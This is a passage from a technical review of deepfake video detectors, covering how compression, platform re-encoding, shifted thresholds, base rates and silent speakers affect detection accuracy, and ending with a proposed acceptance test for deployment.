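Training on FF++ also moves real videos and their fakes further apart in new footage. In the untrained encoder, a DeepSpeak v2 video and its fake had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, or a distance of about 0.35. After training, the similarity was 0.38, or a distance of about 1.1.

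Most of the improvement again comes from ordinary tuning. A linear classifier on the frozen encoder averaged 70.75, and tuning the normalisation layers raised the average to 91.32. Adding the penalty for pairs raised it to 92.36, but two further terms lowered it to 91.97. The best version reached 92.82 by training about 280 times as many parameters as the normalisation layers contain.

The best version beat GenD with DINOv3 on 13 of the 17 datasets, and a statistical test gave a probability of 0.015 that a difference this consistent would arise by chance. The result is probably less certain than that figure suggests, because the test treats the datasets as independent when they include three versions of Celeb-DF, two of DFDC and two of DeepSpeak. Collins's group also used validation videos from DeepSpeak v2 and Celeb-DF++ to help decide when to stop training. When they used only FaceShifter,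 a face swap made from FF++ footage, for this, the average was almost the same, at 92.74.

The improvement is most interesting on DeepSpeak v2, where detectors have the most room to improve. The best version scored 84.4, compared with 80.2 for GenD with DINOv3. On DeepSpeak v1 it scored 89.9, better than GenD with DINOv3 but slightly below GenD with CLIP, which scored 90.2.

FakeSTormer ranks last, but Collins and colleagues warn that it was trained with different preprocessing and do not treat its result as directly comparable. Their in-dataset results show how large the effect of preprocessing can be. On the four FF++ methods, FakeSTormer averaged 85.3 in their pipeline, about 13 points below the 98.4 that Nguyen's group reports, even though it had been trained on the same kinds of fakes and footage. FakeSTormer is designed for consecutive frames, but the common pipeline supplies frames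 spread across the whole video, so its temporal attention probably received much larger changes between frames than it had been trained on.

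## Testing under compression, resizing and re-encoding

Unlike preprocessing, compression alters a video before it reaches the detector's operator, often several times. The operator usually can't control this or find out how many times the video was compressed. Compression can lower a detector's score by destroying the traces of manipulation or by making the video look unlike the training data. Retraining can fix the mismatch with the training data, but it can't restore the lost traces.

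### How a codec removes evidence

A codec is software that shrinks a video for storage and rebuilds it for viewing. H.264 and similar codecs divide each frame into small blocks. A transform closely related to the discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites the pixels of each block as amounts of fixed patterns, which range from an even tone to fine stripes. The amount of each pattern is called a coefficient. The encoder then quantises the coefficients, dividing each by a step size and rounding to a whole number. The decoder multiplies these numbers by the same step size to rebuild the block.

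If an encoder quantises a coefficient of 7 with a step of 4, it rounds 7/4 = 1.75 to 2, and the decoder restores 2 × 4 = 8. With a step of 20, it rounds 7/20 = 0.35 to 0, and the coefficient is lost. In H.264 the step doubles every six quantisation levels, so going from level 23 to level 40 makes it 2^(17/6), or about seven, times as large.

Quantization can erase a seam. For example, suppose a block has only two pixels, one on either side of the seam, with brightnesses of 140 and 147. A transform stores their average, 143.5, and their difference, 7. If the average is unchanged, a quantization step of 4 rounds the difference to 8, so the pixels become 139.5 and 147.5 and the seam remains. A step of 20 rounds the difference to 0, so both pixels become 143.5 and the seam disappears.

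Skin texture and faint seams mostly have small coefficients, so quantisation removes them before it removes strong outlines. Coarse quantisation also adds marks, such as visible edges between blocks and ripples beside sharp outlines. Saga, Lili and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Low-Quality Deepfake Videos Using 3D Residual Vision Transformer*, point out that these marks can hide traces of manipulation or resemble them. A detector that looks for seams can therefore miss a fake or flag a genuine video.

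Li and colleagues studied image detectors on video frames and found that H.264 frames have more coefficients at or near zero than JPEG photographs. The loss of fine detail also made real and generated content more alike.

Codecs save further space by predicting each frame from others. For most blocks, the encoder stores a pointer to a similar block in another frame, plus a quantised correction. If the correction rounds to zero, the decoder copies that similar block unchanged.

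This rounding can erase flicker. In the earlier example, the brightness of one spot on a cheek went from 140 to 146 to 139 in a fake, and from 140 to 141 to 140 in a real recording. If each correction is the difference from the previous decoded frame, rounded to the nearest multiple of 20, every correction becomes zero and both videos show 140 in all three frames.

Prediction can also create flicker in a genuine video. Suppose a face brightens smoothly from 140 to 143, 146, 149 and 152. If the encoder rounds each correction to the nearest multiple of 20, the first three corrections become zero, but the fourth is 12 and becomes 20. The decoder shows 140 for four frames and then 160. Real encoders are more sophisticated, but coarse settings still turn gradual changes into sudden ones. Encoders also store a complete frame from time to time, which can refresh the whole face at once.

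### Separating compression from unfamiliar fakes

Nguyen and colleagues tested detectors on heavily compressed (c40) FF++ videos. A plain TimeSformer trained on NeuralTextures had an AUC of 73.3 on DeepFakes and 54.4 on FaceSwap. FakeSTormer, trained on pseudo-fakes, scored 85.3 and 62.1. The tests combined unfamiliar manipulations with heavy compression, so these scores alone do not show which caused the errors.

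FakeSTormer scored 99.9 on DeepFakes and 97.8 on FaceSwap when the videos were lightly compressed (c23). Under heavy compression, its scores fell by about 15 points on DeepFakes and 36 on FaceSwap. These drops are due to compression rather than unfamiliar forgery methods, because its training included no FF++ fakes at either compression level.

Even light compression can cause a large drop in accuracy if the detector was not trained on compressed video. *Why Do Facial Deepfake Detectors Fail?* (2023) reports that a pre-trained detector's accuracy fell from 98 per cent on raw videos to 61.2 per cent when the same videos were encoded with H.264 at level 23. *Explaining Deepfake Detection by Analysing Image Matching* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that the artefact features several networks had learned from raw video were vulnerable to compression.

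The drop to 61.2 per cent may overstate the loss of evidence, because compression could have pushed the scores of many real videos over the threshold without changing how the videos rank. The 2023 paper reports that compression causes many false positives. Detectors trained on c23 video routinely score above 95 on c23 tests, so compression at level 23 evidently leaves enough evidence for a detector that has learned to use it.

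A tester can measure how much evidence compression destroys by training and testing a detector at the same compression level, which largely removes the mismatch between training and test data. Saga's group did this with a hybrid of a convolutional network and a video transformer, whose AUC on FF++ fell from 99.9 at c0 to 98.4 at c23 and 92.5 at c40. *DiffFake* (2025) also retrained its detector, which learns only from real videos, for c23 and c40 and still found that heavier compression could have a significant effect.

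The table compares the accuracy of Saga's network at c23 and c40 with published results for three detectors that classify single frames. Each figure is for one manipulation method. F3-Net analyses frequencies, meaning how much coarse and fine detail an image contains. SurFake checks the face's surface geometry for anomalies, and Multi-domain includes filters that remove compression noise.

| Detector | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
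|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFake | 98.5 → 88.5 | 97.3 → 75.6 | 98.3 → 84.9 | 90.2 → 52.8 |
| F3-Net | 97.3 → 92.1 | 97.7 → 84.7 | 98.2 → 88.8 | 89.1 → 58.3 |
| Multi-domain | 99.0 → 95.2 | 98.6 → 86.9 | 99.2 → 90.2 | 91.8 → 70.4 |
| Saga and colleagues | 96.8 → 94.3 | 98.9 → 91.1 | 97.5 → 91.4 | 92.9 → 76.8 |

Accuracy falls least on DeepFakes and most on NeuralTextures, where two of the single-frame detectors fall below 60 per cent. A result for "FF++ at c40" therefore depends heavily on which manipulation methods the test includes.

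Compression also matters when researchers make pseudo-fakes. When Nguyen's group trained TimeSformer on pseudo-fakes made from c0 instead of c23 video, its AUC rose from 90.7 to 94.9 on Celeb-DF v2 and from 85.1 to 88.4 on average over six datasets. It rose even on the internet videos in WildDeepfake, from 70.9 to 75.3.

One possible reason that cleaner training video helps with compressed test video is that the software blends frames after decoding them. In a frame from c23 video, shifting or resizing the altered copy also moves its compression marks, so they no longer line up with those around the face. The network can learn to detect this misalignment, but the final encoding of a real deepfake may hide it. Another is that frames from c0 video have more fine texture, so the two parts of the blend can differ in more ways. A developer could test the first explanation by blending c0 frames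 and then encoding both the real videos and the pseudo-fakes at level 23.

### Blur, noise, JPEG and resizing

Many papers test robustness by degrading the images directly, which is easier than re-encoding video. Nguyen and colleagues applied six kinds of degradation to FF++ at five severity levels. The table shows the average AUC over the five levels for FakeSTormer and three detectors that judge single frames.

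| Detector | Contrast | Saturation | Blocks | JPEG | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face X-ray | 88.9 | 96.0 | 94.7 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 58.0 |
| SBI | 92.3 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 | 62.2 |
| LAA-Net | 95.0 | 97.0 | 94.9 | 75.2 | 73.2 | 57.5 |
| FakeSTormer | 97.6 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 92.9 | 81.6 | 65.4 |

Changes in colour or contrast and block-wise distortions do little harm. Blur and noise, which remove or obscure fine detail, lower every detector's score. FakeSTormer's largest advantage is on JPEG compression, where it scores 13.8 points above SBI. Its use of several frames may help, but the detectors also differ in network and training, so the table cannot show whether temporal attention is responsible. Averaging over five levels also hides the level at which each score starts to fall.

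Yermakov and colleagues plotted AUC against the strength of blur, JPEG compression and resizing for GenD, Effort and Forensics Adapter, pooling results from their 14 test datasets. Their blur filter was 2⌈3σ⌉ + 1 pixels wide, where σ is the strength of the blur and the brackets mean rounding up. At σ = 2 this is 13 pixels, almost the width of one of CLIP's patches. For the resizing test, they shrank the face crop from 224 pixels to 114 or 64 and enlarged it again, using six interpolation methods. A crop 64 pixels wide has 8 per cent of the original pixels, and the face itself is about 49 pixels across.

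GenD's training includes random blur and JPEG compression, so the blur and JPEG curves do not measure robustness to unfamiliar damage. Resizing is closer to a new condition. All three tests also apply the damage after the software has cropped the face. In a low-quality upload, the face detector has to work on the damaged frame and may not find a face.

JPEG compresses each frame separately, so a JPEG test misses the effects of a video codec copying blocks from one frame to the next. For a detector with temporal attention, the tester should encode whole videos and then repeat face detection and cropping.

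### Videos passed through social platforms

Uploading a video usually changes its resolution as well as its compression. In *Bridging the Gap*, Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) studied the effect on FF++ videos, using an existing collection of 3,360 videos that other researchers had shared on Facebook and YouTube in 2021. The fakes came from the four usual methods and FaceShifter. Montibeller's group trained four convolutional networks on unshared videos, separately for each manipulation method, and tested them on shared videos with the same manipulation, so any drop in performance had to come from the platform's processing.

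On Facebook, the networks trained only on unshared videos missed many more fakes than those trained on shared footage, but did about as well on real videos. The results on YouTube were similar. Platform compression led these detectors to classify fakes as real, whereas in the 2023 experiment with raw video, compression produced many false positives. A developer therefore has to measure the direction of the error for each detector.

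Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, uploaded videos to six platforms and measured the compression settings each one used. On the four that used H.264 (WhatsApp, RedNote, WeChat and X), the quality setting was between 22 and 24, about the same as c23. Instagram and TikTok used HEVC, a newer format whose settings are not directly comparable. By this measure, c40 is much harsher than a single upload to any of the H.264 platforms, though the platforms may also reduce the resolution.

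Popular videos go through more than one upload, and each upload can add damage because platforms use different settings and resizing moves the block boundaries. Repeating the same encoding would do little extra damage, because a coefficient already rounded to 8 stays at 8 when the step is 4 again. With different steps, a coefficient can be lost even if neither step alone would remove it. A step of 5 rounds a coefficient of 7 to 5, and a step of 12 rounds it to 12. If the step of 12 is applied after the step of 5, the encoder rounds 5/12 to zero.

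Liu's group simulated chains of up to 30 uploads with the measured settings. The AUC of WaveRep, a detector that relies on low-level traces of generation, fell from 93 to near 50 within five re-encodings. Further re-encodings changed the detectors' scores little, so a tester can measure most of the effect with chains of one to five.

That experiment used fully generated videos and edited videos of many kinds of scene, rather than a standard set of face deepfakes. On the complete benchmark, where 40 per cent of the videos had been re-encoded only once, WaveRep scored 63.8. D3, which measures how image features change over time, had the highest AUC of 18 detectors, at 69.3. This fits the idea that some temporal evidence survives better than fine texture, but 69.3 is still weak. GenD scored 57.0, but this is poor evidence about the effect of compression because GenD was trained on altered faces.

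Even before any re-encoding, new generators and subjects lowered the AUC of Skyra-RL, a detector built on a vision-language model, from 74 to 63. Without this uncompressed comparison, readers could easily attribute the whole loss to the platforms.

### When the encoding gives away the answer

Compression can also raise a benchmark score. If the makers of a dataset download real videos, alter the faces in copies and re-encode only those copies, the fakes have been encoded one more time than the real videos. The detector can then learn to recognise the extra encoding instead of the manipulation.

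An extra encoding leaves a measurable pattern. If a video is encoded once with a quantization step of 3, its coefficients can be 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15. If it was first encoded with a step of 5, the second encoder receives 0, 5, 10 and 15 and rounds them to 0, 6, 9 and 15, so 3 and 12 never occur. A network can learn to detect such gaps anywhere in the crop, including in background areas such as a wall.

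FF++ reduces this risk at c23 and c40 because both real and fake videos go through the same final encoding. The pasted face can still have a different compression history from its surroundings. This difference is a legitimate trace of manipulation because it exists only where the software changed the picture.

Liu and colleagues attribute the very high scores on existing benchmarks of generated video partly to differences in codec and frame rate between the real and fake videos. Collecting real videos from one platform and fakes from another creates the same problem. According to the survey *Deepfake Media Forensics* (2024), social networks weaken forensic traces but add others that can show which network a file passed through.

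A shortcut can form even when every training video has the same compression history. Nakib, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) warn in *PairCLIP-SWA* that a detector which has never seen degraded real images can learn to treat degradation as a sign of fakery. Their detector works on still images, but the warning applies equally to video. A video detector with this shortcut may do well on a clean benchmark and then flag genuine clips as fake after people have forwarded them several times.

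To check for an encoding shortcut, the tester can re-encode all the real and fake videos with the same codec, resolution, frame rate and quality setting, then measure the AUC again. One light pass may not be enough. If the real videos were originally encoded once and the fakes twice, the extra pass brings the totals to two and three, and the detector may still tell them apart. Several passes with varied settings hide the original difference better.

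If the AUC falls after re-encoding, the codec may have removed a shortcut the detector relied on, or it may have destroyed evidence of manipulation. Testing real videos alone can separate these explanations. The tester makes a re-encoded copy of each real video and computes an AUC as if the copies were fakes. Neither set contains manipulation, so an AUC near 50 means the encoding does not affect the ranking. An AUC of 90 means the detector responds strongly to the encoding. Repeating the test with several settings would show which kinds of upload are likely to cause false alarms.

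### Remedies and their cost on clean video

The simplest remedy is to degrade some of the training images at random, as Yermakov's group does for GenD with blur and JPEG compression. Real and fake images must be degraded in the same way, or the detector can learn to tell them apart by the degradation instead of by signs of forgery. GenD still averages 98.0 or more on c23 FF++ with any of its three encoders, so the degradations can't reduce performance much on lightly compressed video. But Yermakov's group did not compare training with and without them, so neither the gain nor the loss is known. Nakib's group left them out because they alter the fine detail that a detector needs.

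Li and colleagues argue that blur and JPEG compression poorly imitate the damage to video, which combines motion blur, resizing and codec artifacts. They instead use the joint training on still images and video frames described earlier, with an added term that pulls together image and video features with the same label. They tried three sets of training data, and each version beat B-Free, the image detector that did best on still images, on both image and video benchmarks. Adding video therefore did not seem to worsen performance on still images, though the comparison does not isolate its effect.

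Fine-tuning on videos from the target platform is more direct. Montibeller's group fine-tuned each network on 280 shared videos, half of them real, after which each caught many more of the shared fakes. Because platforms limit automated uploads, the group also built an emulator that needs fewer than 50 uploaded videos per resolution. For each video, it finds the lowest H.264 quality number that keeps the bitrate no higher than that of the platform's version. It then applies the average of these numbers and the platform's output resolution to any number of new videos.

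Emulated videos worked about as well as shared ones for fine-tuning. The exception was NeuralTextures on YouTube, where networks trained on emulated videos caught fewer fakes but classified more real videos correctly. The group suspects that its fixed threshold of 0.5 caused this difference. If so, the scores had shifted but had not necessarily become less informative. When the group repeated the experiment with uploads from 2025, the results were most consistent on BlueSky, where it could share the whole validation set. On Facebook and YouTube, it could share only 50 of the 140 validation videos in each class, and the emulator had few examples for some resolutions.

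Platforms change their encoders, so this remedy needs regular updates. It could also make a detector less accurate on unshared video. The survey describes a study of still images in which fine-tuning on shared pictures preserved accuracy without erasing what the detector had learned before. That is encouraging, but a developer of a video detector should keep a test set of unshared video and measure any drop in accuracy on it.

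Training only on low-quality video seems riskier. The pseudo-fakes made from c23 video gave weaker results than those made from c0 on all six test datasets, even though the two look only slightly different. A network trained only at c40 cannot learn from evidence that survives at c23 but not at c40. Training on a mixture of levels avoids this, provided each level contains both real and fake videos.

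Frequency features are useful when the video retains its fine detail. F3-Net's accuracy over the four FF++ methods averages 95.6 per cent at c23 but drops to 81.0 at c40, because heavy quantisation removes much of the detail the detector analyses. Multi-domain, which has filters against compression noise, averages 97.2 at c23 and 85.7 at c40. It has the best results on clean video of the detectors compared.

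Saga's network performs slightly worse under light compression but better under heavy compression, averaging 96.5 at c23 and 88.4 at c40. Most of the loss at c23 is on the two face swaps. A convolutional network first processes 16 consecutive frames together, and a transformer with factorised attention then combines the results. The group argues that heavy compression damages single frames more than it damages change over time, so the network should keep spatial and temporal attention separate.

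Their experiments support using several frames more strongly than they support separating spatial from temporal attention. On Face2Face at c40, replacing a convolutional network that handles frames separately with one that handles them together raised the AUC from 84.6 to 91.2. Replacing joint attention with factorised attention raised the AUC from 92.8 to 94.9 on Face2Face and only from 97.8 to 98.4 on DeepFakes. The group ran these comparisons only at c40, so the results do not show whether factorised attention helps more on compressed video than on clean video.

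The explanation also fits poorly with the final design. The convolutional network produces a 14 by 14 grid of features for each frame, and the best version of the transformer uses 14 by 14 patches, so each frame becomes a single token. The spatial step then has no other patches in the frame to compare it with. Smaller patches, which give four tokens per frame, lowered the AUC on Face2Face to 93.4. The gain may come from how the network combines 16 frame summaries rather than from protecting temporal attention against damaged patches.

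The network also does worse on other footage. After training on FF++, it scored 71.3 on DFDC, better than the six detectors it was compared with but far below the 86.4 of GenD with CLIP, which judges single frames. For the FF++ comparison, Saga's group trained and tested at the same compression level. An operator who receives a mix of clean and degraded videos needs one set of weights that works on both, and would have to test the network that way before choosing it.

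## Judging circulating videos: thresholds, false alarms and an acceptance test

Videos circulating online combine the effects of new forgery software, new footage and unknown compression, which benchmark tests try to separate. Many also have subtitles, stickers or several faces. Anyone who checks such videos must choose a threshold and accept the resulting false alarms and missed fakes.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

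Chandra and colleagues collected the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 through TrueMedia.org, which journalists and fact-checkers used from April 2024 and the general public from September. Users submitted a link, uploaded a file or tagged the service's bot on X. The researchers also added posts that X's Community Notes had flagged as possibly manipulated. After removing duplicates and videos without a photorealistic face, the team had 2,036 videos in 49 languages, totaling 45 hours.

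Seven people labelled the material by searching for original recordings and fact-checkers' verdicts and looking for signs of AI, chiefly a mismatch between mouth and sound. They left out anything they could not settle, so the test is probably easier than a real queue, which includes unclear cases. Some labels may also be wrong. The guidelines list crisp lips that match the sound perfectly as a sign of a real video, so a very good lip-sync fake with no traceable original could be labelled real, and a detector that caught it would be marked wrong.

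The team ran three open-source video detectors: FTCN; GenConViT, which combines convolution with a vision transformer; and StyleFlow, which follows changes in a compact code for the face's appearance. The table compares the resulting AUCs with the detectors' AUCs on the datasets from their original papers.

| Detector | Original test sets | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
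| GenConViT | 96 | 63 | 82 |
| FTCN | 87 | 50 | 71 |
| StyleFlow | 95 | 51 | 56 |

Chandra's group reports that video AUC fell by an average of 50 per cent, but the published figures show a fall of 41 per cent, from a mean of 92.7 to 54.7. Both percentages understate the loss. Chance is an AUC of 50, so the average margin above chance fell from 42.7 points to 4.7, or by 89 per cent.

The group fine-tuned each detector on 60 per cent of the collection and tested it on the rest. After fine-tuning, GenConViT flagged 17 per cent of real videos, down from 31 per cent, and missed 35 per cent of fakes, down from 50 per cent. The group reports an average AUC gain of 57.6 per cent, but the figures in the table give 27 per cent. The training and test videos date from the same year and came through the same service, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detectors would handle the next year's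 fakes.

Fine-tuning helped most with videos made by software unfamiliar to the detectors. Before fine-tuning, GenConViT and FTCN were 21 per cent less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models (which generate a picture by gradually removing noise) than on other videos. Fine-tuning reduced this gap to 5 per cent. The gap for videos that mixed real and fake faces shrank from 31 to 17 per cent. The gap for manipulations outside the face grew from 17 to 35 per cent, which is unsurprising because the detectors were built to look at faces.

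Chandra's group tested six commercial video models, using the versions available in December 2024, but could not name them for contractual reasons. The best had an AUC of 79 and an accuracy of 78 per cent, and the next two had AUCs of 70 and 64. The vendors had not seen the test data, whereas GenConViT reached an AUC of 82 after training on about 1,200 videos from the same collection. The group suggests that the vendors' advantage over open-source detectors comes mainly from their training data.

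The group also estimates that trained analysts would be at least 90 per cent accurate, but it did not test any. The estimate comes from a second check of 243 videos, in which the team leader disagreed with the first label on 6.6 per cent. The two labels conflicted over real versus fake on only 2.1 per cent of the videos, and the other disagreements involved the label "unknown". Agreement is a weak substitute for accuracy because two labellers can make the same mistake. The labellers could also search the web, while a detector had only the file.

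### Later tests on circulating media

In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues at Purdue University tested detectors on 173 political videos that had circulated on social media since 2018, with labels backed by outside verification. No detector from academia or government exceeded an AUC of 73.7. Paid tools generally did better, but all the detectors had difficulty. The researchers found that carefully adjusting the threshold improved accuracy but required more expertise than ordinary users have.

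A regularly retrained detector has since scored slightly higher on Deepfake-Eval-2024, in a test by its own developers. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested the April 2026 version of BitMind's detector, which the company updates using fakes and detectors submitted to an open competition. It had an AUC of 82.2 on 814 of the videos (95 per cent confidence interval 79.1 to 84.8). This is not directly comparable with the best commercial model's 79, which came from a version 16 months older, tested on the whole collection. A face-specific model from the same BitMind release scored 99.85 on Celeb-DF v2.

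At a threshold of 0.5, BitMind's detector caught 224 of the 385 fakes and correctly passed 370 of the 429 real videos. With the threshold set to flag only 1 per cent of real videos, it caught 24 per cent of the fakes.

The company also compared versions from November 2025, January 2026 and April 2026 on one set of videos from recent generators. AUC rose from 86.4 to 90.4 and then 93.6. The later versions had trained on other output from those generators, so the improvement shows the benefit of updating, not an ability to detect videos from generators absent from the training data. In a harder test, the April version detected 80 per cent of 17,039 synthetic clips made more than two months after its release. That test included no real videos, so it could not measure the false-alarm rate.

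Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, tested eight detectors, mostly designed for still images, on clips from five social platforms. LAA-Net's accuracy fell from 99 per cent on its benchmark to 69 per cent on the clips. The researchers did not report AUC, so some of that drop could come from a badly placed threshold.

The researchers also added common social-media effects to existing videos. Xception, trained on FF++, was 80.3 per cent accurate without them, 62.4 per cent with subtitles and 48.7 per cent with comments scrolling across the picture. Heavily brightening the face raised another detector's false-alarm rate from 21.7 to 35.0 per cent but barely changed the share of fakes it missed.

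*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) also tested commercial services independently, but only on still images. It ran 36 systems, five of them commercial, on 79 fake and 21 real images chosen to be difficult. Neural Defend, the best of the commercial services, had an AUC of 97.9, caught 98.7 per cent of the fakes it scored and passed 85.7 per cent of the real images. TruthScan had an AUC of 92.3 but caught only 35 per cent of the fakes at a threshold of 0.5, and Hive had an AUC of 90.0 and caught 30 per cent. Neither flagged a real image, so a lower threshold would probably have improved their results on this set.

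### Why a threshold does not carry over

The table shows a made-up detector with a threshold of 0.5. In the last two rows, every score has moved by the same amount.

| Scores | Four real videos | Four fakes | Reals flagged | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.80 | 0 | 4 |
| All 0.2 lower | 0.00, 0.05, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
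| All 0.2 higher | 0.40, 0.45, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 1.00 | 2 | 4 |

The AUC is 100 per cent in every row, but the threshold works only in the first.

New footage can cause such a shift in a network that ends in a linear classifier. If z is the summary vector of a face, w the learned weights and b a constant, then

score = 1/(1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Suppose a platform's processing shifts every video's summary vector z by the same amount, δ. The sum w·z + b then shifts by w·δ. A fake with a sum of 1.5 has a score of 0.82. If w·δ is −2, its sum becomes −0.5 and its score 0.38, so it passes as real at a threshold of 0.5. All the other sums also fall by 2, so the videos keep the same order and the AUC doesn't change. In practice, the shift differs from video to video, and the AUC usually falls too.

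In the DeepSpeak experiment by Richings and colleagues, which comes close to this case, many fakes fell below the threshold despite a high AUC. Miyachi and Uys found a larger gap between AUC and detection rate on still images partly filled in by software. For four such programs, the AUC was between 98.0 and 99.2, but the detector caught only 41 to 53 per cent of the fakes at a threshold of 0.5.

False-alarm rates can shift just as much. In a face-verification system described in *Doctor Trigger* (2026), a threshold that rejected 1 per cent of genuine faces on FF++ rejected 9.7 per cent on DFDC and none on Celeb-DF. The system compares faces with stored records, whose quality also differed on DFDC, so the figures are only a rough guide to how an ordinary deepfake detector would perform.

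Rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot improve the AUC. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026) proves the same for the equal error rate, a common measure for speech detectors. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings flagged. The paper recommends fixing the threshold on one dataset and reporting both kinds of error on another, a test that also works for video.

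Converting scores into probabilities does not remove the problem either. Biswas fitted a conversion on face-swap programs that the detector handled well, then applied it unchanged to others. The probabilities differed from the actual share of fakes by an average of 3 percentage points on programs where the AUC was above 85, and by 45 points where it was below 60.

An operator can reset the threshold using real videos from the place where the detector will run. To flag about 1 per cent of them, the operator sets the threshold at the score that only 1 per cent exceed. This requires no fakes but many real videos, because with only 100, the threshold depends on the one or two highest scores. It controls only false alarms, so the operator still needs recent fakes to estimate how many the detector will miss.

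### When real videos pass and fakes do too

A detector can correctly pass a high share of real videos by calling almost everything real. Ahmad, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints*, trained a detector that uses images and sound, with temporal attention over 16 frames. It scored almost perfectly on FakeAVCeleb, the source of most of its training videos. They then tested it on three other datasets.

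| Test set | AUC | Real videos passed | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | 99.8 | 100% | 99.3% |
| DeepfakeTIMIT, higher quality | 57.3 | 99.1% | 7.2% |
| DeepfakeTIMIT, lower quality | 72.5 | 99.1% | 34.1% |
| DFDM, no added compression | 49.6 | 99.2% | 1.3% |
| DFDM, compression level 10 | 49.6 | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| DFDM, compression level 23 | 49.6 | 92.3% | 9.0% |
| LAV-DF | 51.6 | 63.2% | 38.6–42.8% |

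The results do not support Ahmad and colleagues' conclusion that recognition of real videos carries over to new datasets. On DFDM, the AUC is at chance level, so the detector cannot usefully separate real videos from fakes, and the 99.2 per cent means only that nearly all scores fell below the threshold. At compression level 10, nearly all fell above it. The DeepfakeTIMIT result is not fully independent, because training included 320 real videos from that dataset.

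This failure is more serious than a shifted threshold, since changing the threshold can't fix an AUC of 50. DFDM has no sound, so the detector received silence instead of a voice track, which probably worsened its performance. The fakes themselves are not especially difficult to detect, since GenD with CLIP had its best result on the same dataset.

### False alarms on people who are not speaking

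Even a threshold set on local footage can treat some people unfairly. *When Stillness Looks Fake* tested 16 released detectors on four-second passages from real conversations. On a collection of YouTube conversations, all 16 tended to give people higher fake-scores when they were silent than when they were speaking. With TALL, a silent passage scored higher than a speaking one from the same person 77.8 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The figure was 63.2 per cent for FakeSTormer and between 63.0 and 65.6 per cent for the three versions of GenD.

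The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5 per cent of the 140 real FF++ test videos. At those thresholds, the false-alarm rate for people in the YouTube conversations was a median of 10.6 percentage points higher in silent passages than in speaking ones. Resetting the thresholds on the conversations narrowed the gap, but the median rates were still 7.4 per cent for silent passages and 2.8 per cent for speaking ones.

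FF++ is a likely source of this bias. Lips move less in its fakes than in its real videos, and only about ten of the 2,142 real training clips examined had as little measured mouth movement as a typical silent passage. To test this explanation, the researchers retrained one detector, DFD-FCG, on different fakes. It ranked a silent passage above a speaking one 78.3 per cent of the time after training on DeepFakes, but 51.6 per cent of the time after training on FaceSwap, which hardly changes lip movement.

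A forger could exploit the same weakness. When the researchers gave the Celeb-DF++ fakes twice the lip movement of natural speech, TALL caught 29.0 per cent of them, compared with 72.3 per cent when the lips were still. Operators should therefore measure false alarms separately for listeners and speakers, particularly if they check interviews or video calls.

### When fakes are rare

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 videos, of which 1 per cent are fake. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real videos. It therefore raises 95 true alarms from the 100 fakes and 495 false alarms from the 9,900 real videos. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are correct.

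In general, the share of alarms that are right is

πt/(πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of videos that are fake, t is the share of fakes caught and f is the share of real videos flagged. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, 47 per cent of the videos are fake. With that mix, 94 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be right. A fact-checking desk that receives only suspicious clips may therefore find a detector useful when a platform scanning every upload does not.

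Lowering the false-alarm rate helps a great deal. If the detector flagged 1 per cent of real videos and still caught 95 per cent of fakes, about half its alarms would be right. No published result on circulating video comes close. BitMind caught 24 per cent of fakes when it flagged 1 per cent of real videos. At those rates, 10,000 uploads containing 100 fakes would produce 24 true alarms and 99 false ones, and 76 fakes would get through. The false-alarm rate may be lower on ordinary uploads than on the suspicious clips in Deepfake-Eval-2024, so an operator would have to measure it on its own material.

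Adding a second detector helps less if it shares the first one's mistakes. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, about 90 fakes and 25 real videos would trigger both, and 78 per cent of the joint alarms would be right. But detectors trained on the same data tend to share mistakes. Real footage of a silent listener may trigger both, for example, so the operator has to measure how often both flag the same real video.

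An alarm is best treated as a reason for a person to check the original file and its source. If only 16 per cent of flagged videos are fake, automatic removal would take down about five genuine videos for every fake.

### An acceptance test

The operator should write down the limits before running the test to avoid changing them after a disappointing result. The limits depend on the expected share of fakes, the number of alarms that reviewers can check and the harm from each kind of error. The steps below start with the checks that take the least effort. A failure at any step should stop deployment until the developer has fixed the cause.

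1. Compare the detector with a linear probe, using the same encoder, training videos and test videos. The earlier audit showed how well such a probe can do on some benchmarks. The tester resamples the test videos many times and recalculates the difference in AUC each time. Stop if the 95 per cent interval for the difference includes zero, because the detector has then shown no clear gain over the encoder's general features.

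2. Test manipulation types left out of training and report each one separately, with the results for individual programs beneath it. With 200 fakes of one type, a measured catch rate of 80 per cent has an interval of about 74 to 85 per cent. Stop if the lower end is below the limit for any type the operator expects to receive, however good the average is.

3. Re-encode real and fake videos in the same way, using the codecs, resolutions and repeated uploads that the operator expects. Stop if the catch rate falls below its limit, or if re-encoding alone pushes the false-alarm rate on real videos above its limit. A high AUC on the original files does not compensate for either.

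4. Collect recent videos from the actual queue, including silent people, subtitles and groups of faces. People should label them from original recordings and other outside evidence, without seeing the detector's score. The tester should report unresolved cases and count every file that gets no score. Stop if performance on any important group is below its limit, or if there are more unscored files than reviewers can check by hand.

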